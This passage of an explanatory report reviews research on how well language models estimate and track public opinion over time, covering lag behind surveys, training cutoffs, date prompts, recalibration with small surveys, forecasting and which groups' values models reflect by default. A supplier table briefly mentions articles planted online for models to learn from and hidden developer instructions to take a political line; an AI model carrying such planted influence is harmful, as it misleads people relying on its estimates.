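Daryani and colleagues used a shuffling test to check whether the models' predictions reflected when each country had changed. Suppose a country became more secular between 2006 and 2012, and then moved toward self-expression between 2012 and 2018. If a model predicts these two steps in the right order, the match gets worse when the steps are swapped, so that its step for 2006–2012 is compared with what the country did in 2012–2018. If the model predicts the same diagonal move across the map in both periods, swapping the steps makes no difference. The drop in the average cosine after shuffling therefore measures how well the model's predictions reflect the timing of change.

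| | All 36 countries that moved | The 14 with four waves |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.05 (could be chance) | 0.10 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.00 (could be chance) | 0.03 (could be chance) |

The countries with four waves give a stronger test, because three steps can be shuffled in more ways than two. Claude's result for all 36 countries was only just distinguishable from chance, and Gemini's was the only result that held in every version of the analysis. Qwen would have ranked first if models were judged only by the size of their movements, since it captured the largest share of the distance in the steadily moving countries, but its predictions showed no sign of matching when any country had changed.

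Reversals are harder still, because a model can't get them right by continuing the general trend. Six countries clearly doubled back on the map: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Their paths turned by between 129 and 169 degrees (180 would be a complete reversal). The researchers counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's predicted path turned by at least 120 degrees at the same wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn.

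The models did this in four of 24 cases. Claude and GPT reproduced Japan's reversal, GPT reproduced Indonesia's and Gemini reproduced Jordan's. The distance requirement matters because a tiny fluctuation can also form a sharp angle. Claude's predictions for Zimbabwe turned by 150 degrees at the right point but covered only 19% of the distance. Qwen's predictions never turned sharply. Six countries are too few for a precise success rate, but the result is a bad sign for using models to detect a backlash, such as the recent fall in American acceptance of same-sex relations.

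### Which year an undated answer describes

Most people who ask a model what Brazilians think don't mention a year and presumably want to know about the present. To see which period the models describe when no year is given, Daryani and colleagues found which of a country's survey waves was closest to each model's answer and counted the years between that wave and the latest one. The average lag was 4.5 years for Gemini, 4.7 for Qwen, 6.0 for GPT and 7.0 for Claude.

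An earlier study seems to contradict this. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) found that models' answers were closest to those in the latest survey wave. They asked eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, to estimate how people would answer questions from the World Values Survey. The basic prompt named neither a country nor a year, so the results show whose opinions a model gives by default, not how well the model can describe a particular country on request.

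The comparison between countries covered 144 questions and 66 countries and territories from the latest wave. The score is one minus the average normalized distance. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.90 for the United States and 0.89 for Chile, but 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. The other models had much the same pattern, with the United States, Chile and Canada near the top and Myanmar, Egypt and Bangladesh near the bottom. DeepSeek-R1 comes from a Chinese company, but its answers were not especially close to those of people in China.

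Some of these gaps arise because opinion in Egypt is unusual by world standards, so any answer near the world average will be far from it. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by also scoring the average of all the countries' answers. DeepSeek-R1 matched opinion in the United States about as well as that average did, but for most countries it did worse than the average. Asking in the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. For China, switching from English to Chinese raised the average score from 0.81 to 0.84. The score reached 0.88 when the Chinese prompt also told the model to answer as someone from China and gave five real Chinese response distributions as examples.

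Their test of change over time was much smaller. It used 75 questions that appeared in all of the last three waves, and only countries where the model scored about as well as the world average. That left between five and eight countries for each of five models, and too few for the other three. For GPT-5, they were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. The researchers used the latest wave to choose these countries. Since the models fell short of the benchmark in most countries, this selected places that they matched relatively well in that wave, which gave the latest wave an advantage over the older ones.

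The two studies are still easy to reconcile, because Daryani and colleagues also found that the latest wave fits best on average. Claude's mean distance was 0.180 from the latest wave, 0.184 from the one before and 0.227 from the one before that. But when they matched each country separately, the latest wave was the closest for only 13 of the 36 countries. This can happen if a few countries have changed a lot. Suppose a model's answer is 0.12 from the new survey and 0.10 from the old one in each of two countries, and 0.10 from the new survey and 0.30 from the old one in a third. The average distance is 0.11 for the new surveys and 0.17 for the old ones, so the new surveys fit better on average even though the model's answer is out of date in two of the three countries.

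The lag needs cautious interpretation because even a model with no bias toward the past would show one. No survey is later than the latest one, so any error in a model's answer can only make it look older. Picking a wave at random for each of the 36 countries would give an average lag of about 1.2 waves. Claude's lag was 0.97 waves, which is not clearly different from random. Gemini and Qwen had shorter lags, at about 0.7 waves, and their median lag was zero because the latest wave was the best match for more than half the countries.

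The same applies to ChronoCulture, where the newest survey was the best match for an undated answer in only 46 to 48% of cases. Saha and colleagues compared the results for Llama-3.3-70B with chance. The newest survey was the best match 55% of the time in countries with two survey dates, compared with 50% by chance, and 36% of the time in countries with three or more, compared with 31% by chance. The undated answers therefore favored the present only slightly. They are better described as belonging to no particular year than as about six years old, so adding a fixed number of years is not a sound way to correct for the lag.

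### Opinion that moves within weeks

Values surveys are years apart, but campaign polls appear almost daily. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used answers that had been collected from various models nearly every day during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They compared the models' predictions of the shares of people who viewed Kamala Harris and Donald Trump favorably with the results of five national polls.

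All nine versions that gave usable answers about Harris overestimated her favorability, by 10 to 40 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%, when the polls showed a nearly even split. The errors for Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points. GPT-4o gave the same figure for Trump throughout the campaign, while a version of Claude Sonnet with internet access changed its figure almost every day. Internet access made the estimates move more, but it didn't make them consistently more accurate. Daily changes in a model's estimates may only reflect its latest search results, so they don't show that it is following public opinion.

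The study is better evidence of how well the models predict the level of public opinion than of how well they track changes in it. The prompt asked the models to predict the answers to an exit poll after the election, and a forecaster could reasonably give the same prediction for that poll all autumn. The five polls also came from different organizations, and some covered all adults while others covered registered or likely voters, so the differences between them don't form a reliable trend. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

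### What a better test would need

The values surveys in these studies end in 2023 at the latest, because the eighth wave of the World Values Survey isn't out yet. All of them took place before the companies released the models, so the results may have been in the training text. That makes the poor scores more striking, but it also means that the tests measure how well models reconstruct past opinion. A tracking system has to detect changes that happen after its training, and a model could reconstruct the 2000s well without being able to do that.

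Saha and colleagues, Daryani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues all had the models state percentages directly. A model may contain information about an earlier period that such a prompt doesn't bring out, even if the prompt includes a date, and further training might bring it out. Kim and Lee's system, for example, uses the answers that new respondents gave in each year, which gives it information about change that these models lacked. Its average errors don't show how much of each change it captures, but the ratio and the shuffling test would work on its estimates too.

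Stronger models than any of these were available by December 2026 and may do better, though the results so far don't show steady progress. GPT-5.4 was accurate at both dates more often than GPT-4o and gave the same estimate for both less often. But when opinion had moved by 0.20 or more and the model's estimates moved at all, GPT-5.4 captured a median of 26% of the change, compared with 36% for GPT-4o.

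The eighth wave could provide a cleaner test. Before the data come out, developers could record their models' estimates for each country and fieldwork year, along with estimates for the seventh wave from the same prompt. They could then compare the predicted changes with the real ones and with a prediction of no change.

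## Keeping the system up to date

A trained model does not update itself as public opinion changes. For example, a model with a training cutoff in January 2026 contains nothing about the war with Iran that began a month later, or about Americans' views of it. Developers can tell the model the date, give it recent polls or news, train it further, or pay for a new survey, but the cheapest of these options help least.

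### Why a model trails the public

The training cutoff is the best-established cause, although developers' published dates are approximate. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may contain information from up to a few months after its stated cutoff, for example because the developer collected user ratings later. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, possibly one for each stage of training. A poll from the month after the stated cutoff is therefore not a safe test.

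Slow publication adds to the delay. Even a model trained in December 2026 would have no GSS answers newer than 2024, because the 2026 round isn't out yet.

Old text also outweighs new text in training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured which month's versions a model predicted best and called that month its "effective cutoff". The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions older than 2023. New collections of web pages contain many old copies, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly.

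The models that matched their stated Wikipedia date most closely had trained on a collection that deliberately included the newest copy of Wikipedia three times. When the developers removed the repeats, the best match moved to an earlier date. This is fairly direct evidence that the amount of text from each period affects which version of a page a model reproduces. It probably affects the opinions a model reproduces in the same way, because poll stories from 2005 stay online alongside those from 2025, but this is a conjecture.

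People also keep writing about a month's events for years afterward, so a model's training data probably contains little about the last months before its cutoff. This too is an inference. It would explain why a model can identify a recent change but give few details about it.

Sometimes a model has the new information and still gives the old answer. In July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, and Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various places were in. At least 20 could usually name the new province when the question mentioned the reform. When it didn't, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in no more than 11% of cases. The questions used old addresses, so some models may have interpreted them as being about the old provinces. Phan and Nguyen suspect that the large amount of older text in the training data is responsible, but they did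 not examine any of that data.

Post-training can also set the date a model gives as current. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, trained small models on example conversations after shifting every year mentioned in them by the same amount, such as 200 years. When asked for the current year, the models gave the shifted year. This shows that examples used once in post-training can determine what date a model states, but not that they determine whose opinions it reproduces.

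The training cutoff doesn't fully explain poor tracking. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) had seven models estimate the results of yearly surveys of computer-security staff from 2017 to 2025. The estimates matched the surveys about equally badly for years before and after the models' cutoffs, and hardly followed the changes between years. Security staff are a narrow population and the models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, but the result agrees with the finding that undated answers don't correspond to any particular year. A newer model may therefore have the same problem.

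### Telling the model the date

Adding a date to the prompt takes almost no effort, but in the values surveys it barely improved the estimates on average. The Vietnamese study suggests that the date's position matters. Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With the date there and reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models that had information about the reform still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and the date worked better for nearly all of the models that Phan and Nguyen compared. When models reasoned before answering, this wording eliminated purely outdated answers for seven of eight.

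A model can give the right date and still use verb tenses that imply a different year. van Adrichem and colleagues gave models the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and recorded whether "was" or "is" was the more likely next word. The year at which the preference switches from past to present tense is the year the model's verbs imply. Putting the year in one small model's system prompt changed the year it gave in 94.6% of 351 trials, but changed the year implied by its verbs in only 1.7%. For the best of the other models, which was much larger, the second figure was 53.3%.

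Adding a date to the question can also make a model change correct answers. When the question included a date, two models in the Vietnamese study moved places whose province had not changed into a neighboring one, and accuracy on those places fell by 18 to 21 points. Similarly, a model asked what people think "as of December 2026" may report a shift in opinion that did not happen, so developers should also test the prompt on stable opinions. Adding a date also cannot supply results from a poll that the model was never given.

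### Supplying polls and news

A search tool can supply that poll, but published experiments with synthetic respondents are discouraging. Morris and colleagues tried live news, newer models and combinations of models, and some of these changes made the answers worse. An earlier study, *Synthetic Sampling Report II* (Morris, Leff and Enns), tested the newer model GPT-5 against a survey of 1,500 adults, giving it each person's voting record and an answer to an attitude question. This did not reliably help either, and one estimate about immigration was off by 11.3 points. Verasight, which published both reports, has a commercial interest in such results, but they are consistent with those for models that had internet access during the 2024 campaign.

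One likely failure is that the search returns old and new results together. In the Vietnamese study, seven small models with no information about the reform answered 71 to 98% of questions correctly when they received an up-to-date passage. When they also received an old passage, 14 to 30% of their answers were out of date, and labeling each passage with its date reduced that by at most four points. Five models that already had information about the reform gave outdated answers in no more than 5% of cases, but they also differed from the other seven in size or developer. For public opinion, it is probably safest to give the model one table of dated results for the same question, because a set of articles may mix polls that worded the question differently.

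Heavy coverage of an event can make a system overestimate changes in public opinion. Suppose a plane crash leads the news for two weeks. A search for opinions on air travel will then return mostly articles about the crash, many quoting frightened passengers. A model that relies on them may predict a sharp rise in fear, although most people's views have hardly changed. The articles don't show how typical those passengers are, and the model may count twenty reports of the same interview as twenty pieces of evidence.

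A developer can use past events to estimate how much the system usually overreacts. If the system predicted changes averaging eight points and polls found changes averaging two, the developer could multiply future predictions by 0.25. But some events cause large changes in opinion. George W. Bush's approval rose 35 points in September 2001, and the same correction would have reduced a perfect prediction of that rise to about nine points. The developer can distinguish the two kinds of event only with a poll, and the poll's result may be a better estimate than any the model could give. In Pew's trial, repeating the last approval figure was more accurate than using synthetic respondents.

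### Training on newer text

Further training costs more but can change what the model contains. Chu and colleagues' models, trained on weekly news, followed opinion about the coronavirus fairly well, but not people's views of their own finances. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a second stage of pretraining on a smaller, curated collection moved the year implied by two models' verbs from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024. Fine-tuning on conversations with shifted years changed the stated year but mostly failed to change the implied one. So a fine-tuned model may look up to date because it gives the right date, even though much of what it learned in pretraining stays the same.

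A developer shouldn't assume that training a model on text from 2026 will give it the opinions of 2026. *When More Data Is Not Enough* compares surveys of attitudes to gender with BERT models further trained on English text from individual decades between the 1910s and the 2010s. The best match did not always come from text written in the survey's own decade, and adding more decades of text did not steadily improve the match. The effects of major events seem to appear late in writing, which also seems to preserve old assumptions about men's and women's work. This evidence is limited because BERT is a small, old model and the study covers only gender.

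Training on new material can also damage what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *LLMLagBench* cites this risk and the cost as reasons developers rarely make major updates to a released model. Losing older information would be serious for opinion work, because the system would no longer have a reliable baseline for measuring change. After any retraining, the developer should repeat the tests for earlier years and use new polls to test the current year, since the old test polls may now be in the training data.

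### Recalibrating with a small survey

Regularly repeating a small probability survey is the most expensive remedy, but the only one that measures what people think now. Wei and Zhu's correction can then remove the model's average error on each question. They note that a language model is especially convenient for new survey questions, because it can predict responses from the wording and a respondent's profile without training on earlier answers.

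How much the model should count depends on how wrong it usually is. If $S$ is the survey result, $M$ the model's estimate, and $e_S$ and $e_M$ their typical errors, a simple combined estimate is

$$wS+(1-w)M,\qquad w=\frac{e_M^2}{e_M^2+e_S^2}.$$

Suppose a random sample of 400 people puts approval of a policy at 36%, with a typical error of 2.5 points, and the model puts it at 46%. If the model has usually been off by six points, the survey gets 85% of the weight and the combined estimate is 37.5%. If the model has usually been off by 12 points, the survey gets 96% and the combined estimate is 36.4%, so the model barely changes the survey's estimate. Both calculations assume that the survey's error and the model's error are unrelated.

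Other researchers are working out how to mix the two sources person by person. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) describes a "mixed subjects design", which treats human answers as the standard and a model's predictions as possibly useful extra information. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) counts each synthetic answer as a fraction of a real one, so at a weight of 0.1, 200 synthetic answers would count as 20 real ones. The method searches for combinations of sample size and weight that narrow the margin of error without making it falsely small.

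A small survey can correct a model that is ten points off, but it can't confirm a two-point shift from one month to the next. The margin of error for a change between two random samples of 400 is about seven points, and for two samples of 1,000 it is still more than four. Like any poll, a small survey also misses the people who never answer, and Pew's opposite errors on Iran and masks suggest that each question needs its own correction.

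### Forecasting from the last poll to today

Between surveys, a tracking system's estimates are forecasts, even when they look like measurements. An estimate for December based on a June poll is a six-month forecast. Anyone who publishes it should compare it with the simplest alternatives, such as repeating the June figure or extending the recent trend.

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, made such comparisons with the GSS. In the broadest test, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which has a September 2021 training cutoff, received results up to 2010 for 16 questions and predicted the 2024 results. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for repeating the 2010 figure. It predicted the right direction for 14 of the 15 questions whose results had changed.

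For 14 of the 16 questions, though, the model predicted a change of only two or three points from the 2010 figure, while the real changes averaged about nine. It predicted that support for abortion for any reason would rise from 44% to 46%, but support reached 60%. The two larger predicted changes, on legal marijuana and health spending, account for nearly half of the model's advantage. The model's training text could also have included GSS results up to 2018, so the test doesn't show how well it would forecast 14 years ahead without having seen later results. Ghenis also reports that language models beat a straight line and two standard time-series methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, by a factor of 2.2 on historical data.

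A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to predict the 2024 results. The prompt gave six earlier figures for the share of Americans who considered same-sex relations "not wrong at all", from 11% in 1973 to 57% in 2018 and 62% in 2021. The table compares the model's prediction with simple calculations from the same figures.

| Method | Prediction for 2024 | Error in points |
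|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14 |
| Continue the rise from 2018 to 2021 | 67% | 12 |
| Repeat the 2021 figure | 62% | 7 |
| Straight line fitted to all six figures | 61% | 6 |
| Actual result | 55% | |

GPT-4o also gave a range of 66 to 72%, which should have had a 90% chance of containing the real figure. Its ranges were too narrow on other questions as well. Those meant to contain 80% of the 2024 results contained only 59%.

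The 2021 web survey missed many of the most religious Americans, which may explain part of the seven-point fall. The 2024 figure is only two points lower than in the 2018 face-to-face survey. But Gallup also recorded a seven-point fall, between 2022 and 2023, so the change is unlikely to be just a fault in the GSS. Gallup's result came out before GPT-4o's cutoff, and the prompt did not include it. The test therefore shows how GPT-4o extends a trend from old figures, not how it would forecast with the latest polls.

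### Why a backlash defeats extrapolation

When opinion reverses, extending the old trend produces a larger error than repeating the last known figure, because the forecast keeps moving in the old direction. For example, if support for a policy had been rising by two points a year and then falls by two points a year, after three years the last known figure will be six points too high and the extended trend will be 12 points too high.

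A backlash is especially hard to foresee because the earlier change helps cause it. As gay couples become more visible and win legal rights, their opponents have more reason to organize, and politicians have more reason to take up the issue. Measured acceptance can rise steadily while this opposition forms. The training data of a model trained during the rise also includes years of text describing it, which may strengthen the model's tendency to predict further increases.

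Liberal attitudes on different issues can move in opposite directions. Between 2021 and 2024, acceptance of same-sex relations fell in the GSS while support for abortion for any reason rose from 56% to 60%. Acceptance of same-sex relations fell by seven points among Republicans, five among Democrats and ten among people under 30, whom forecasters often expect to make the country more liberal as older generations die. These group figures come from small samples and may partly reflect the change in method, but they are a reason to track each question and group separately.

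### Predicting opinions on issues that don't exist yet

An old model can still have some use when a new issue arises. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, just before the pandemic. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) used the model as a "cultural time capsule". They had it write as either a strong conservative who had voted for Trump or a strong liberal who had voted for Hillary Clinton. The prompt briefly explained that there was a pandemic and a controversy about, say, face masks, and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 then completed.

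The researchers tested 49 issues in 179 wordings, with 500 completions for each wording and party. They used software to score whether each completion was closer in meaning to "good idea" or "bad idea". In 84% of cases, the liberal and conservative answers differed in the same direction as in surveys taken during the pandemic. This match was not guaranteed, because psychologists have linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014.

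The model got some issues wrong. Its simulated conservatives were more willing than its simulated liberals to require proof of vaccination for flights, and more afraid of the virus. When asked to explain their fear, the conservatives often called the virus a foreign weapon, while liberals who weren't afraid tended to trust the government and scientists. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such mistakes may show where politics could have gone another way.

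The test covers only which party would be more favorable, not how many people would hold each view. Random guessing would pick the right party half the time. Many of the issues are also related, so a model could do well mainly by associating liberals with public-health rules and conservatives with personal choice. The result supports using an older model in a tracking system to guess how a new issue will divide people, then running a poll to find out how large each side is.

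Current AI systems with search may forecast much better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did in these studies without current information. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that AI systems with search tied with professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The professionals had led clearly in 2025. But forecasting events well doesn't guarantee good estimates of how a whole population will answer a survey, so these systems still need to be tested on opinion questions.

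### An update routine

How often to update the system depends on how fast the opinion can change. Trump's approval fell seven points in ten weeks, so a six-month-old figure is of little use. For attitudes toward same-sex relations, a yearly survey would usually be enough. The schedule below would suit a system that tracks both kinds of opinion.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every month | Ask the same questions with the same model and prompt, and save the estimates |
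| Before each new poll comes out | Record the model's forecast, the last poll result and the trend line |
| After each new poll | Compare all three with the result and update the correction for that question |
| Every three months | Run a small probability survey that includes stable, fast-moving and new questions |
| Before changing the model or prompt | Run the old and new versions together, so that a difference between them doesn't look like a change in opinion |
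| Every year | Add newly released surveys, retrain if the model has fallen behind, and repeat the tests for earlier years |

Some developments justify a survey before the next scheduled one. A war, a court ruling or a change of president can alter both opinions and the links between them, as when liberals and conservatives switch sides on presidential approval. If the estimate jumps only when the model is given news, the developer can't tell whether public opinion moved or only the coverage did. An early survey is also justified when two models that used to agree start to give different answers, or when another organization's series reverses direction, as Gallup's did in 2023. A new issue with no earlier poll needs a survey before anyone publishes a percentage. And if the forecast's past errors are too large for the decision at hand, for example ten points when the two sides are four points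 apart, a survey is needed even in a month with little news.

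## Finding whose values the data suppliers have put in

A system with fresh data can still lean toward the views of the people who supplied its questions, text, ratings or rules. This skew can be accidental, as when most of the available text comes from one country, or deliberate, as when a government orders companies to keep a topic out of their models. The two need different remedies because a developer can usually correct accidental skew once someone has measured it, but a supplier with a motive may try again.

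Most research on the subject measures a model's default answers, the ones it gives when the prompt names no population, rather than its estimates of what a population thinks. A model with liberal default answers could still estimate conservative opinion accurately, just as a liberal pollster can. Default answers therefore show which way the data suppliers have pushed a model, but they are only indirect evidence of errors in its estimates of public opinion.

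| Supplier | What they control | Accidental skew | Deliberate influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Questions, wording, treatment of "don't know" | Questions built on one culture's assumptions | Wording chosen to produce a result |
| Publisher | What people can read and copy online | Far more text in English than in other languages | Articles planted for models to learn from |
| State | What the media may print | Propaganda meant for citizens ends up in training data | Orders to block topics in models |
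| Raters and writers of example answers | Which answers a model learns to give | Hardly any raters over 65 | Instructions to favor one side |
| Developer | Data mix, filters, written rules | Reuse of another company's model output | A hidden instruction to take a political line |
| Customer | Which system, questions and groups to pay for | Choosing a model without comparing it to others | A contract that demands certain answers |

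### Pollsters and publishers

Pollsters decide which opinions to collect data on. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Marginal Distributions* that the World Values Survey grew out of a European project and that Western assumptions affect both its questions and how researchers interpret the answers. A model that matches the survey perfectly has matched only the answers to those questions, and people in Morocco or Myanmar might have asked different ones.

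Dropping "don't know" answers can turn a minority into a majority. Suppose 40% of people support a policy, 30% oppose it and 30% don't know. Without the last group, support becomes 40/70, or 57%, and a model trained on that figure will show majority support that doesn't exist. Santurkar and colleagues left "refused" out of their distance measure because it has no place on an ordered scale, and compared refusals separately. Without that separate comparison, a test can't penalize a model for giving an opinion too often, as Pew's synthetic respondents did.

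Publishers usually skew a model without meaning to. More than 93% of the training text for GPT-3 was in English, much of it American. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which an early version of the model summarized laws, speeches and philosophy from several countries. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. It preserved the meaning of United Nations documents better, perhaps because diplomats from many countries had negotiated the wording. The study consists of close readings of a model that no longer exists, but it offers rare evidence of how pretraining text affects a model before much post-training has masked the effects.

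### Raters and the move toward liberal, wealthier groups

The best-known early evidence about post-training comes from Santurkar and colleagues, although the models they tested are now long out of date. They put 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They then compared the distributions of the models' default answers with those of the US public and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any model was.

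Models with only pretraining came closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models with post-training came closest to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. The table gives some of the scores from Santurkar and colleagues. The models in the second and fourth columns had post-training. (AI21's j1-grande may have had some too.)

| Group | OpenAI davinci | OpenAI text-davinci-003 | AI21 j1-grande | AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta |
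|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's later model was further from every group in the table, including liberals, than its earlier model was. Scores fell by 0.053 for liberals and 0.111 for the very conservative, and the smallest drops were for liberals and the wealthy. One reason for the drops is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and no real group is that unanimous. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. AI21's scores changed much less, and moderates and the poorest group still had the highest scores, so post-training doesn't have to produce this shift.

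The raters are a plausible cause of the lean, even if nobody intended it. The workers whom OpenAI described in an earlier paper were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian, and almost none were over 65. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated answers for the models it sold. They also found that all nine models poorly matched older people, widowed people and frequent churchgoers, groups that an online hiring service would have trouble recruiting. The lean varied by topic, with the two most liberal models closer to conservatives on religion.

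The more worrying result for a tracking system is that telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved most models' scores by similar amounts for each group. The groups that a model had matched badly by default therefore still scored lower than the others.

### Which countries' views come out by default

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, tested one model from Anthropic, where they worked, on 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. Its default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, even though Anthropic's written rules for the model included principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United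 States. The raters were mainly North Americans who roughly matched the US census. They represented the US population better than a pool of young graduates would, but they did not represent people in countries such as Turkey. Changing the amount of training on ratings had no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled.

Naming a country in the prompt moved the model's answers toward those of people in that country, and sometimes well past them. About 31% of Russians told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how someone from Russia would respond. Asking in Russian instead hardly helped: the answers stayed closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians.

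Newer models responded better to local languages in Liu and colleagues' tests, but their default answers still fit Americans better than Egyptians. This was true even of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

A developer's home country can still affect the values its model expresses. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions rate political figures, and describes how a region can affect the ratings through the choice of training text, the languages a model supports, and moderation policies that follow local norms or laws. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up an unusually large part of its training. Outsiders can't easily separate these effects because companies don't release the training data.

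### The stage at which a model picks up its stances

Santurkar and colleagues compared finished models, so they couldn't see when the shift took place. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, trained small Llama and Qwen models and tested them at intervals along the way. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and let them answer in their own words. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

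Post-training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. The researchers found that the example answers mostly set the model's stances, and did so quickly. They used two popular collections of examples, WildChat, where 72% of the relevant answers were neutral, and Alpaca, where 67% were supportive. Training on WildChat raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised neutral answers by one point and supportive ones by 15.

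Neither collection's makers set out to teach a view on immigration. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so a developer who trains a model on it copies some of OpenAI's caution without deciding to. This is probably one of the most common ways one company's rules end up in another company's model.

Preference optimization usually changed less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which slightly understates it, since the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another. They think the changes were generally small because the two answers in a pair mostly took the same side and differed in length, tone or style, so raters usually couldn't pick an answer that expressed a different value. When the researchers built 9,453 pairs with one answer for a position and one against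 it, and rewarded the supportive one, the share of supportive answers on immigration rose by 53 points with one method and 15 with a second. It did not rise with a third, which penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point.

So the people who write or select example answers may matter more than the raters, whose influence depends on which choices the developer gives them. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones might behave differently, but Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Engels and colleagues that found a similar pattern in the safety behavior of Google's Gemini.

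### Changing the chatbot or waiting a month

A customer influences the result just by choosing a model. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score the same 40 actions by the last four US administrations twice a day from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The scale ran from −5 to +5 for each action's long-term effect on Americans. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

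Changing the supplier usually made more difference to the scores than waiting almost a month. On the same day, two different chatbots typically disagreed about an action by 0.67 to 0.88 points. Over 25 days, the scores from Gemini, Sonnet and both Opus settings changed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, even though the order of the actions also changed from day to day. The exceptions were the two Opus settings, which differed from each other by 0.38 points, and Mistral, whose scores changed by about 1.0 over the 25 days because the company replaced the system partway through.

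These differences are modest on an 11-point scale, and Vasilyev considers the judgments robust. Different chatbots gave the same action opposite signs only about 4% of the time. All five ranked the administrations in the same order, with averages of +2.65 for Obama, +2.04 for Biden, −0.67 for Trump's first term and −2.95 for his second. The chatbots may agree because the evidence supports their ratings, or because the companies that make them train on similar text and hire similar people. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test whether the scores would change if the prompt hid which president was responsible. The chatbots were also judging consequences, so the averages don't measure what Americans think of the four administrations.

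Vasilyev's results also show how a developer can change a measurement without the customer noticing. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface on September 27, the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and its stated confidence fell by more than a point, although the prompts had not changed. On five days in mid-September, Opus 5 gave far more actions a score of zero, and nobody outside Anthropic knows why.

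### Do multiple-choice answers mean anything?

Several researchers doubt that poll questions reveal a model's stance. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner argue that models react more to the order and labels of the options than to their content. A model that is guessing will spread its answers evenly, so it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. This might partly explain why early pretrained models seemed close to low-income moderates. It also fits Suh and colleagues' finding that an untuned Llama-2-7B matched Pew's results hardly better than giving every option the same share.

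Röttger and colleagues object to the format for a different reason. As Vasilyev reports, they found in 2024 that a model may take one position when forced to choose an option and another when it can answer freely. Vasilyev also cites a 2026 study by Barmettler in which models' abstract political positions did not predict how they would vote in actual referendums.

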